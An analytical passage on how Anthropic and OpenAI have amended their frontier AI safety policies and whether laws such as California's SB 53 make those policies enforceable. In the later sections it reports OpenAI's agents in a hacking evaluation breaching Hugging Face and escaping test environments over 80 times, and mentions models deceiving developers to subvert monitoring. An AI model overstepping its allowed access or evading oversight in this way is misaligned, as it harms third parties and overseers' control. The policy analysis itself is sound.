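At Anthropic, the two executives whom the safety policy restrains most, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, also propose changes to it. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees can object to an amendment but can't block it, so the board could amend the policy to remove their veto over risk reports that rely heavily on marginal risk. The board is less likely to do this because the Trust can replace most of the directors. At OpenAI, leadership approves changes and a board committee reviews them.

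Anthropic's policy has no waiting period for amendments. The May 2025 version required Anthropic to publish a change before it took effect, but the current version allows publication on the day the change takes effect. A notice period of even a month would give staff and critics time to object while the old rule still applied.

The table lists Anthropic's main amendments. It omits versions 3.1 and 3.3, which mostly reworded thresholds and clarified existing rules.

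| Version | What became looser | What became stricter or more open |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | No tests fixed in advance; up to six months between rounds of testing, instead of three | Written reports on models' abilities and safeguards |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | No promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | A new threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
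| 2.2 (May 2025) | Security standard excludes sophisticated insiders | — |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No pledge to pause | Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | — | The Trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Fewer staff see the unredacted risk reports | The company must disclose each redaction |

Anthropic's changes mostly loosen what it must do before going ahead with a model and tighten what it must disclose or let others review. The new duties may well be useful, but they require Anthropic to give up much less than a duty to stop would.

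The May 2025 amendment narrowed the security standard just before Anthropic had to meet it. It was especially easy to make because it mainly changed a footnote. Karnofsky reports that people had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required Anthropic to stop even technical staff with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he thinks Anthropic probably met that lower standard even without one of its main new controls, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems.

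The amendment settled the disagreement in favour of the standard easier to meet. It would have raised much less suspicion a year earlier.

### Exceptions for reckless rivals

Anthropic could have lowered its safeguards without rewriting its old policy, because the policy already contained an exception. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, trace how this exception grew. In the 2023 version, it covered only an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From version 2.0, it applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and it promised to "invest significantly" in making the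 case for regulation to the US government.

The broader exception relied on a marginal risk argument, which every developer can use. Suppose existing models create a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and ten companies each release a model that adds 0.1 percentage points. Each company can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they double the risk to 2%.

OpenAI's 2025 exception is narrower than Anthropic's old one, because it applies only once a rival has released a high-risk system. A release is easier to confirm than a forecast that a rival is about to pass a threshold. OpenAI must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, which Anthropic's exception did not require. But OpenAI itself judges whether the change would increase the overall risk, and once a dangerous rival model is available, it is easier to conclude that another would add little risk.

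Under its current policy, Anthropic treats marginal risk as a normal part of some decisions. If it finds that the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with rivals, it must explain what it knows about their models and safeguards and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. That is more disclosure than the old footnote required. However, the old footnote committed Anthropic to serious lobbying if it used the exception, whereas the new rule requires an account of whatever lobbying it has done. (Anthropic also says it will "strive" to promote its industry recommendations through policy advocacy.)

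### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy opened with a pledge not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe until its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed the pledge. Williams and Freund point out that it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the commitments that still apply regardless of what its rivals do.

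The new version of Anthropic's policy separates the company's own plans, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The old policy would have required Anthropic to protect model weights against state-backed attackers at a higher threshold, but this is now only a recommendation. Once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the old policy also required a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. According to GovAI, Anthropic no longer commits to writing such a case, though its risk reports may include some of the same material.

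The Risk Reports and the Roadmap were meant to make up for some of this. Anthropic used to write reports arguing that it had met a required standard. A Risk Report instead describes how much risk remains, whatever the level. By 2 April, five weeks after publishing the first Roadmap, Anthropic had completed two of the Roadmap's non-binding goals. It had launched some ambitious security research projects and written an internal report on data retention. It then replaced the research goal with more detailed goals for the projects. Launching a project is a modest achievement, so the later goals are a better test of the Roadmap.

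Three commitments still depend on what competitors do:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall safety and delay until it can.
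- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

None of these commitments requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, or when Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are. One careless company is enough to release Anthropic from the second commitment. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and version 3.1 clarified that it remains free to do so, but any company already has that freedom.

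GovAI describes this as a change of starting point. The old policy started from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if rivals didn't match them. The new one starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic raises if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic used to need evidence about its rivals to justify going ahead, and now it needs that evidence before any promise to delay applies. The change matters a lot because evidence about other companies' unreleased models is scarce.

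### Did Anthropic have to drop the pledge?

Anthropic argues that its old policy would have led to requirements that no company could meet alone. It cites a judgement by the research organisation RAND that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible". Karnofsky wrote in February that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no way to be ready except to pause, possibly for years, or to restrict the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

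The RAND quotation doesn't establish that the security minimum in Anthropic's old policy was out of reach. It refers to RAND's fifth and highest security level, but the minimum corresponded to the fourth, according to GovAI. Anthropic had said only that it might need a higher level. Its current recommendations for the industry also call for roughly the fourth level, which may still be out of reach for a company growing as fast as Anthropic.

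The forecast was better founded. In November 2026, less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had met its new threshold for automated research. Under the old policy, reaching the closest equivalent threshold would have required at least protection against state-level attackers. The definitions differ, so Anthropic might not have crossed the old threshold on the same date. But it probably removed the pledge shortly before keeping it would have become very expensive. The conflict Anthropic predicted was therefore real, and the pledge would have been most valuable in that situation.

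Anthropic also argues that pausing while others continue could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. This argument depends on Anthropic using its position to reduce risk by more than its own progress adds. Any company that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can make the same argument, and most of them probably do.

### Pressure on the measurements

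Karnofsky's most original argument is that harsh consequences distort risk assessment. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold could force the company to stop, everyone involved has a reason to find that it hasn't. He writes that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" of this kind, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. Two weeks before it rewrote its rules, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a research threshold.

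Karnofsky's admission is valuable because he worked on the assessments, and it is more credible because it reflects badly on his employer. He is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he isn't a neutral witness on the rewrite as a whole. His argument, however, applies to every rule with consequences. A drug company has strong reasons to find its own medicine safe, so governments have a regulator check the evidence rather than let the company sell the drug regardless of the trial's results. In its rewrite, Anthropic removed the consequence first and moved more slowly on outside review.

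The November announcement somewhat supports Karnofsky's argument. Anthropic could have waited for clearer evidence before declaring the threshold met. Under the new policy, the declaration didn't force it to stop, which may have made it easier for the company to be honest. But the announcement appeared in a share prospectus, where leaving out bad news carries legal risks.

### Would a pause have persuaded anyone?

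When Anthropic wrote its first policy, it hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it ended up in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Nine months after activating ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, it still couldn't show that the biological risk was high, despite supporting a large laboratory trial. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

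Karnofsky concludes that a company pausing on evidence like this would look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He adds that a pause agreed through regulation is easier to get if nobody expects to win the race without it, and that whoever is leading is the most credible party to propose one. Williams and Freund are more hopeful about pausing, arguing that it would have been a credible signal of danger. They expect a weaker reaction to a report in which a company admits unacceptable risk but defends a release.

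OpenAI's pauses later in 2026 attracted a lot of attention, but they followed a break-in at another company, so they don't show how people would react to a pause based on ambiguous laboratory results. They do weaken Karnofsky's assumption that rivals would simply take advantage of a pause, because Anthropic paused some of its risky work the same summer, although it had its own break-ins to deal with.

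### Does a goal without a penalty still work?

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks for weapons-related requests are stronger than they would have been without the old policy. Researchers worked on the classifiers largely because of it. Engineers then had to build them into the products, other staff had to handle complaints and requests for exemptions, and partners who sold the models on other platforms had to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, but they cooperated because the goal was written down and the Responsible Scaling Officer followed it across departments. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result justified the effort, but his is one of the most detailed inside accounts of a safety policy changing what a company did.

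He thinks most of the force came from everyone knowing that leadership had publicly declared the goal, and little from the threat of a halt. If so, the Roadmap can work nearly as well, because missing a goal would still embarrass the company and hurt people's performance reviews. He compares it to running a 5K, where trying for a personal best gives a better time than trying for the world record.

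But when staff did the jailbreak work, Anthropic could not launch certain models without it, so both kinds of pressure were present. Anthropic credits the policy with making safeguards a launch requirement. Karnofsky accepts that it is an open question whether the Roadmap will be as powerful. A fair test would be a Roadmap goal that conflicts with an important release, since fear of embarrassment may be enough to make a company build a filter but not to make it delay a product.

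### What the critics say

Critics' most common complaint is that people had relied on the pledge. Some recall Anthropic employees describing the policy as a firm commitment, and say that people made career decisions because of it, though they have given few specific examples. Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it couldn't back out later. He also accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. But he says he always saw the policy as a first version, and that the exception for reckless rivals was there from the start.

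His reply is accurate about the text but doesn't fully answer the complaint. The pledge was at the front of the document and the exception was in a footnote. A reader could reasonably have expected Anthropic to adjust its tests and safeguards over time without expecting it to remove the duty to stop. GovAI's analysis largely accepts Anthropic's reasons for the change, but also says that the company failed to correct the impression that the pledge was binding.

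Karnofsky, asked what a commitment is worth if the company can revise it at any time, answers that this one took about a year of hard work to revise. The need to persuade colleagues did slow the change, but another company's staff might agree in a week. The revision seems to have done Anthropic little commercial harm, judging by the reported valuation for its share sale later in the year. Future executives may conclude that they can drop a safety pledge without losing much money, which makes the remaining pledges less credible.

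Williams and Freund worried in March that other companies would copy Anthropic's weaker commitments without copying its new reports. In July, the Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had both weakened their pledges to pause. This fits the worry, but both companies faced the same competition as Anthropic and might have weakened their pledges without its example.

Some critics also object that Anthropic treats the lack of political will as something that can't be changed. One commenter on Karnofsky's post had expected the broken commitment and was saddened more by his "shirking-of-responsibility stance" on government regulation. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for it. The objection is strong because it follows from Anthropic's own argument. Karnofsky himself writes that "we can't leave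 this up to the companies".

Williams and Freund were negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly and added other measures. They prefer the last option. But Anthropic could still have made other firm promises after dropping the pledge. They suggest minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals, or board approval before any release above a certain level of ability. Either would have been a small burden, and an auditor could have checked it.

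### A two-company game

A simple game shows why a company might regret making a promise alone. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to hold back a risky model or proceed with it. Higher numbers are better for the company that receives them.

| | B holds back | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A proceeds** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

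If B holds back, A gets 4 by proceeding and 3 by holding back. If B proceeds, A gets 2 by proceeding and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by proceeding whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both proceed and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose any company that proceeds receives a penalty. Proceeding gains a company 1 point whatever its rival does, so a penalty above 1 makes holding back the better choice. Take a penalty of 1.5. If its rival holds back, a company gets 2.5 (down from 4) by proceeding and 3 by holding back. If its rival proceeds, it gets 0.5 (down from 2) by proceeding and 1 by holding back. Both companies then hold back and get 3 each.

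A company that adopts a safety policy is trying to impose this penalty on itself. If the penalty for breaking or amending the policy is below 1, the company proceeds anyway. If the penalty is above 1 but only A has such a policy, A holds back, B proceeds, and A gets 1 instead of the 2 it would have had with no policy. Anthropic says it wanted to avoid this situation.

A could instead promise to do whatever B does. Suppose A can see B's choice before making its own. B then gets 3 if it holds back and 2 if it proceeds, so it holds back. But A's promise also needs a penalty for breaking it, because once B has held back, A could get 4 by proceeding.

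The matching promise also fails if A can't see what B is doing. Suppose A holds back unless it detects B proceeding, and it has a 40% chance of detecting this in time. If B proceeds in secret, it has a 40% chance of getting 2 and a 60% chance of getting 4. That averages 3.2, more than the 3 it would get by holding back. B prefers to hold back only if the chance of detection exceeds 50%.

False alarms make the problem worse. If A mistakes B's restraint for proceeding 20% of the time, B's average payoff from holding back falls to 2.6 (80% of 3 plus 20% of 1). The chance of detection then has to exceed 70%.

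Anthropic's competitor commitments depend on what other companies are doing, but Karnofsky writes that it is very hard to know the state of competitors' safeguards, or even what their internal models can do. He sees the commitments mainly as a signal of intentions, and says that solving the coordination problem would need a different mechanism. The commitments require "clear" or "strong" evidence before Anthropic must delay, so two careful companies with such commitments might both proceed if they couldn't verify each other's conduct.

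### What the game leaves out

Real companies choose repeatedly, and they can slow down by a week or a year. Repeated choices can encourage restraint, because a company that proceeds today may lose its rival's cooperation tomorrow. But there are about a dozen frontier developers, and a larger group is harder to monitor and more likely to include one that refuses to cooperate. The game also leaves out the people who would suffer in a catastrophe, so an outcome that suits both companies could still be far too dangerous for everyone else.

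The payoffs also assume that both companies prefer mutual restraint to a race. Karnofsky denies that the industry is in a prisoner's dilemma today, because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. Suppose B thinks the danger is exaggerated and values mutual restraint at only 1 because it would be stuck in second place. Even if A matches B's choice perfectly, B gets 2 by proceeding and 1 by holding back, so it proceeds. If A holds back, B gets 4 by proceeding, so a penalty would have to exceed 3 to stop it. B has no reason to write such a penalty into its own policy, so the penalty would have to come from someone whose rules B can't amend.

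## When does the law make a company's own policy enforceable?

A statute can make a company's own policy enforceable by requiring the company to follow it, while leaving the company to write the rules. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety policy. A developer that breaks its own policy therefore breaks the law, and the state can fine it. The violation is civil, not criminal.

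California has used this method before. Since 2004, a state law has required commercial websites that collect personal data to post a privacy policy, and a site that ignores its own policy can violate that law. The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed the general idea in 1982 under the name "enforced self-regulation". Under his proposal, a government agency would approve each company's rules before they took effect and could send back weak ones. SB 53 requires no such approval. The state can object if a developer's document skips a required topic, but the law sets no minimum level of safety that the document must promise.

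### What SB 53 requires

The statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Who has it | When |
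|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Continuously, with a review every year |
| Publish any material change, with a justification | Large developers | Within 30 days |
| Publish a report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones must summarise their risk assessments | By the time of release |
| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
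| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Always |

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, protection of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its oversight. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable chance that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing an attack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

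A developer can describe its approach to safeguards without promising much. For example, if its policy says "We apply the safeguards that our leadership considers appropriate," a prosecutor would struggle to show that the company had broken it.

The rule on changes is also lenient. On its face, it lets a company amend its framework, release a model that the old version would have blocked, and publish the new version up to four weeks later. The company must justify the change publicly, but it doesn't need the state to accept the justification.

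The ban on false statements extends beyond the framework to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary policy, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Legislators added that exception late. A California Legislature analysis shows that amendments also lowered the maximum fine, which had been $10 million, and limited some categories of reportable incident to cases where harm occurs.

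Because of that last change, it isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the July breach of Hugging Face, an attack by hundreds of OpenAI's agents. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or a realised catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception. That exclusion arguably doesn't apply to OpenAI's agents, which were in a hacking evaluation, but the state would still have to show that they used deception and that their conduct showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

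Only the attorney general can sue for the fine, which depends on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. But the law lets risk and safety staff sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. An employee has to show that the whistleblowing contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

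New York and Illinois have followed California's approach, and the European Union has a similar one. The table draws mainly on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws up to June 2026 by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 | Approved by June 2026 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
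| Safety document | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish, with risk assessment and safeguards | Follow; a published summary can be enough |
| Harms covered | Mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Also disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used any | Optional, with the same disclosure | Required | Not required by the Act; expected under the Code, with exceptions |

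New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. But according to CSIS, New York's law lacks the whistleblower protections that most of the other laws contain. Illinois went further than both states on compulsory outside evaluation, which California and New York considered but removed before their bills became law.

In Europe, by contrast, the AI Act itself requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The voluntary Code of Practice is one way to show that they have done so. A company that refuses to sign it, as Meta did, must satisfy the European Commission some other way. A vague policy is less useful as a defence here because the duty to reduce risk comes from the Act.

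California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have created a duty of that kind. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down completely. The bills that later became law mostly require companies to do what the industry had already begun doing.

### Could Washington override them?

Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI legislation in 2025 and dropped it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override existing and future state AI laws. Gallagher points out that the White House didn't propose replacing them with federal requirements for safety frameworks.

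An executive order can't normally cancel a state statute, so SB 53 stays in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. By its own terms, the law does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The contract exception could matter to companies that sell models to the military.

In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the California Attorney General's office counted three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. None had displaced SB 53 by mid-November 2026. Its fines haven't changed either, judging by a 2026 copy of the state code in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025).

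### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "High" for hacking ability. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its own policy required at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

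The disputed rule calls for safeguards against misalignment in models with High hacking ability, meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI replied that the rule applied only to models that had High hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It called the policy's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that the model lacked this autonomy.

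OpenAI's reading has some basis, because the policy's entry on High hacking ability warns specifically about models that can also act alone for long periods. But the reason for a rule isn't usually a condition on it. A low speed limit outside a school exists to protect children, but it still applies when none are there. Nathan Calvin, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler all thought the wording was clear.

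The factual part of OpenAI's defence is also uncertain. Nolan reports that the company has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks alone. If the policy required OpenAI to show that the model lacked this ability, the uncertainty would have counted against release, but OpenAI reads the policy as requiring safeguards only if the model has the ability.

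It is hard to predict how a judge would settle this. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against whoever wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it "liberally" to achieve its purposes. But judges are reluctant to fine anyone for breaking a rule that was unclear beforehand.

OpenAI might have avoided the problem by amending the sentence before the release and publishing a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it.

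The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public. California sued OpenAI in November, but over the July breach. The title page of the attorney general's complaint cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53. The unfair-competition law covers "unlawful" practices, so the state could try to use it to raise a breach of SB 53. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what SB 53 forbids. But no court has decided what it means for a developer to comply with its own framework.

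### Do companies write less when the law holds them to it?

A company that faces penalties for breaking its own promises has a reason to make fewer of them. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep two documents, a voluntary policy and a separate one written to satisfy the law. For each company, the table compares one commitment across the two documents.

| | Voluntary policy | Compliance document |
|---|---|---|
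| Anthropic, on models that could significantly help people with basic training make biological or chemical weapons | "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" | Risk tiers with no binding safeguards attached, according to Gallagher |
| OpenAI, on models that can attack many well-protected systems without human help | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No deployment while the remaining risk is above "acceptable levels" |

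OpenAI's pair is easier to judge because the two documents define the dangerous ability in nearly the same words. The voluntary policy calls it Critical and the compliance document calls it Tier 3, but the consequences differ. Under the compliance document, reaching Tier 3 doesn't by itself stop any work, and a model "may be approved for continued development" if the remaining risk is acceptable. The compliance document is the one California can most easily enforce, but it lacks the rule that came closest to working as written when OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August 2026.

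On 28 May 2026, almost four months after releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI published a compliance document that it identifies as its framework under SB 53. The document also omits the rule at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because it doesn't require misalignment safeguards at the tier that matches High. If OpenAI released a similar model today, the Midas Project would have a weaker case. It could still argue that the voluntary policy counts, since OpenAI says the two documents "together" describe its practices.

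Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and published its compliance framework shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher calls the result a dual-track system, in which the detailed commitments have no legal force and the legally binding document is vague. She wrote this for the Midas Project, so her account isn't neutral. But a footnote in Anthropic's voluntary policy confirms the division. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense, meaning harms such as existential threats, and leaves statutory definitions to "separate compliance frameworks".

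Companies may have innocent reasons for keeping two documents. The law's threshold for a catastrophe is 51 deaths or serious injuries, while Anthropic's policy is about far larger disasters. OpenAI's voluntary policy, unlike the law, applies regardless of how much computing power went into a model, and OpenAI also has to satisfy both California and the European Union. These reasons explain why a company would write a second document, but not why that document would omit a duty to halt.

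OpenAI's legal document goes further than its voluntary policy in some respects. It covers large-scale manipulation of people, which the voluntary policy doesn't track, and commits the company to consider every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. The law evidently made OpenAI address subjects it had left out, although OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory".

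A penalty of at most $1 million alone seems too small to make a company rewrite its safety policy. But an official finding that a developer broke its own framework could help other plaintiffs, including shareholders who want to sue the directors, so a cautious lawyer would want few precise promises in the legal document even if there were no fine.

SB 53's ban on false statements still gives voluntary policies some legal force. For a promise outside the compliance document, the law mostly requires the company to be honest about whether it is keeping it. If Anthropic dropped its ASL-3 protections, it could violate SB 53 by continuing to tell the public that it had them, but probably not if it disclosed the change.

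One remedy is to have an outside body write the standards. Gallagher points to American accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it, so that no public company chooses the rules for its own accounts. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed licensed private bodies that would play a similar role for AI. The policy writer Dean Ball, by contrast, considers SB 53's lack of prescription arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to settle on the best standards. The two positions are compatible if the outside body consists of engineers who can revise the standards quickly, but no such body has authority over AI developers yet.

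### Suing over deception

Older laws can apply to a voluntary policy if the company misleads people about it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that it mattered to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The FTC has often treated privacy policies as promises to customers. In 2012 Facebook accepted an FTC order to settle charges that it had deceived users about privacy, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. The penalty came only after the second failure because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. A safety policy is also harder to connect to customers' choices than a privacy policy. A hospital choosing an AI supplier might well care how the company contains its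 models, but someone who uses a chatbot for recipes may never have heard of the policy.

Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* that on 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the July breach, so the breach can't have prompted it. The inquiry may end without charges.

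California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments, and says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. To prove deception, the state has to show that the lapses made OpenAI's public statements misleading. The state also claims public nuisance, for which it has to show that unsafe testing threatens a considerable number of people. It argues that this harm outweighs the testing's social value.

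Getting evidence may be the hardest part. The state needed subpoenas to learn whether OpenAI had done what it said. The complaint says OpenAI answered them with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has shared information and worked constructively with the attorney general.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally in June 2026, before the breach. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General accuses them of hiding ChatGPT's risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. The suit has ten counts, including negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Alabama opened an investigation of OpenAI's safeguards in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's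 *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). These states don't need a law like SB 53, because general consumer-protection law already covers what a company tells the public.

### Investors and contracts

Investors can sue if false statements about safety cost them money. Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, they must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss.

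A general promise to behave well usually isn't enforceable. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive left over breaches of the company's ethics code. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected the claim because it read the code as stating aspirations rather than facts. A developer could make the same argument about a policy full of words like "strive" and "aim". The argument would be harder to make about a sentence such as "we completed these tests before release", which is either true or false.

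The same court was stricter about known problems in a 2023 case against Facebook, holding that a company can mislead investors by describing a danger as something that *might* happen when it already has. A developer could mislead investors in a similar way by warning that its models could escape their test environments when some already had.

Companies that sell shares to the public face a stricter rule. Buyers can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement without proving that the company knew it was false. Anthropic's statements about safety in its October filing and later amendments therefore carry more legal risk than the same statements would in a blog post. But the rule protects investors' money, so a company can satisfy securities law by disclosing that its safeguards are weak.

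A contract can require a company to implement the safeguards it promised. The person suing has to show that there was an agreement, that it included the safety promise, and that the company broke that promise. A policy on a website normally isn't an agreement, because readers give nothing in return for it. Someone who took a job because of a safety pledge might argue that the company should compensate them for relying on it, but they would need a clear promise and a good reason to think it would last. Anthropic's policy is, by its own terms, voluntary and a "living document", which makes that argument hard to win.

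A large customer could negotiate a clause requiring a developer to follow its published policy, and could specify which version. Governments can also negotiate terms. The safety conditions that California's attorney general secured when OpenAI restructured in 2025 were part of a binding agreement, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO report. If so, the state could enforce those conditions without proving that OpenAI had deceived anyone. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it gives nobody a similar claim.

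### Fines compared with revenue

Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. This figure is an unaudited run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year. The European Union instead bases its fines on turnover, the revenue a company took in over the previous financial year.

For a company growing this fast, run rate and annual turnover can differ widely. Sherwood News put OpenAI's run rate at $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. If it rose steadily between those figures during 2025, turnover for the year would have been about $13 billion, less than a fifth of the $70 billion run rate reported the following September. The table uses the rough turnover estimate for Europe and the $70 billion run rate for the two states. New York's figures come from Governor Kathy Hochul's office, which gave them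 when she signed the law.

| Law | Maximum fine | What it would mean for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 7.5 minutes of revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | About 23 minutes of revenue at most |
| EU AI Act | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | About $390 million, or 11 days of 2025 revenue |

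California's original maximum penalty of $10 million would have equaled about 75 minutes of OpenAI's revenue. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so a missing safeguard could count as one violation or as a new one every day. But even a hundred violations at the current maximum would cost OpenAI about half a day's revenue.

The consumer-protection laws set smaller fines per violation, but the total depends on how a judge counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 from each OpenAI defendant for each violation, and Florida for up to $10,000. If a judge counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, California would collect $400,000. If the judge instead counted each misled customer, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion. California courts have accepted large counts. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302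 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, after the trial judge counted the misleading communications separately.

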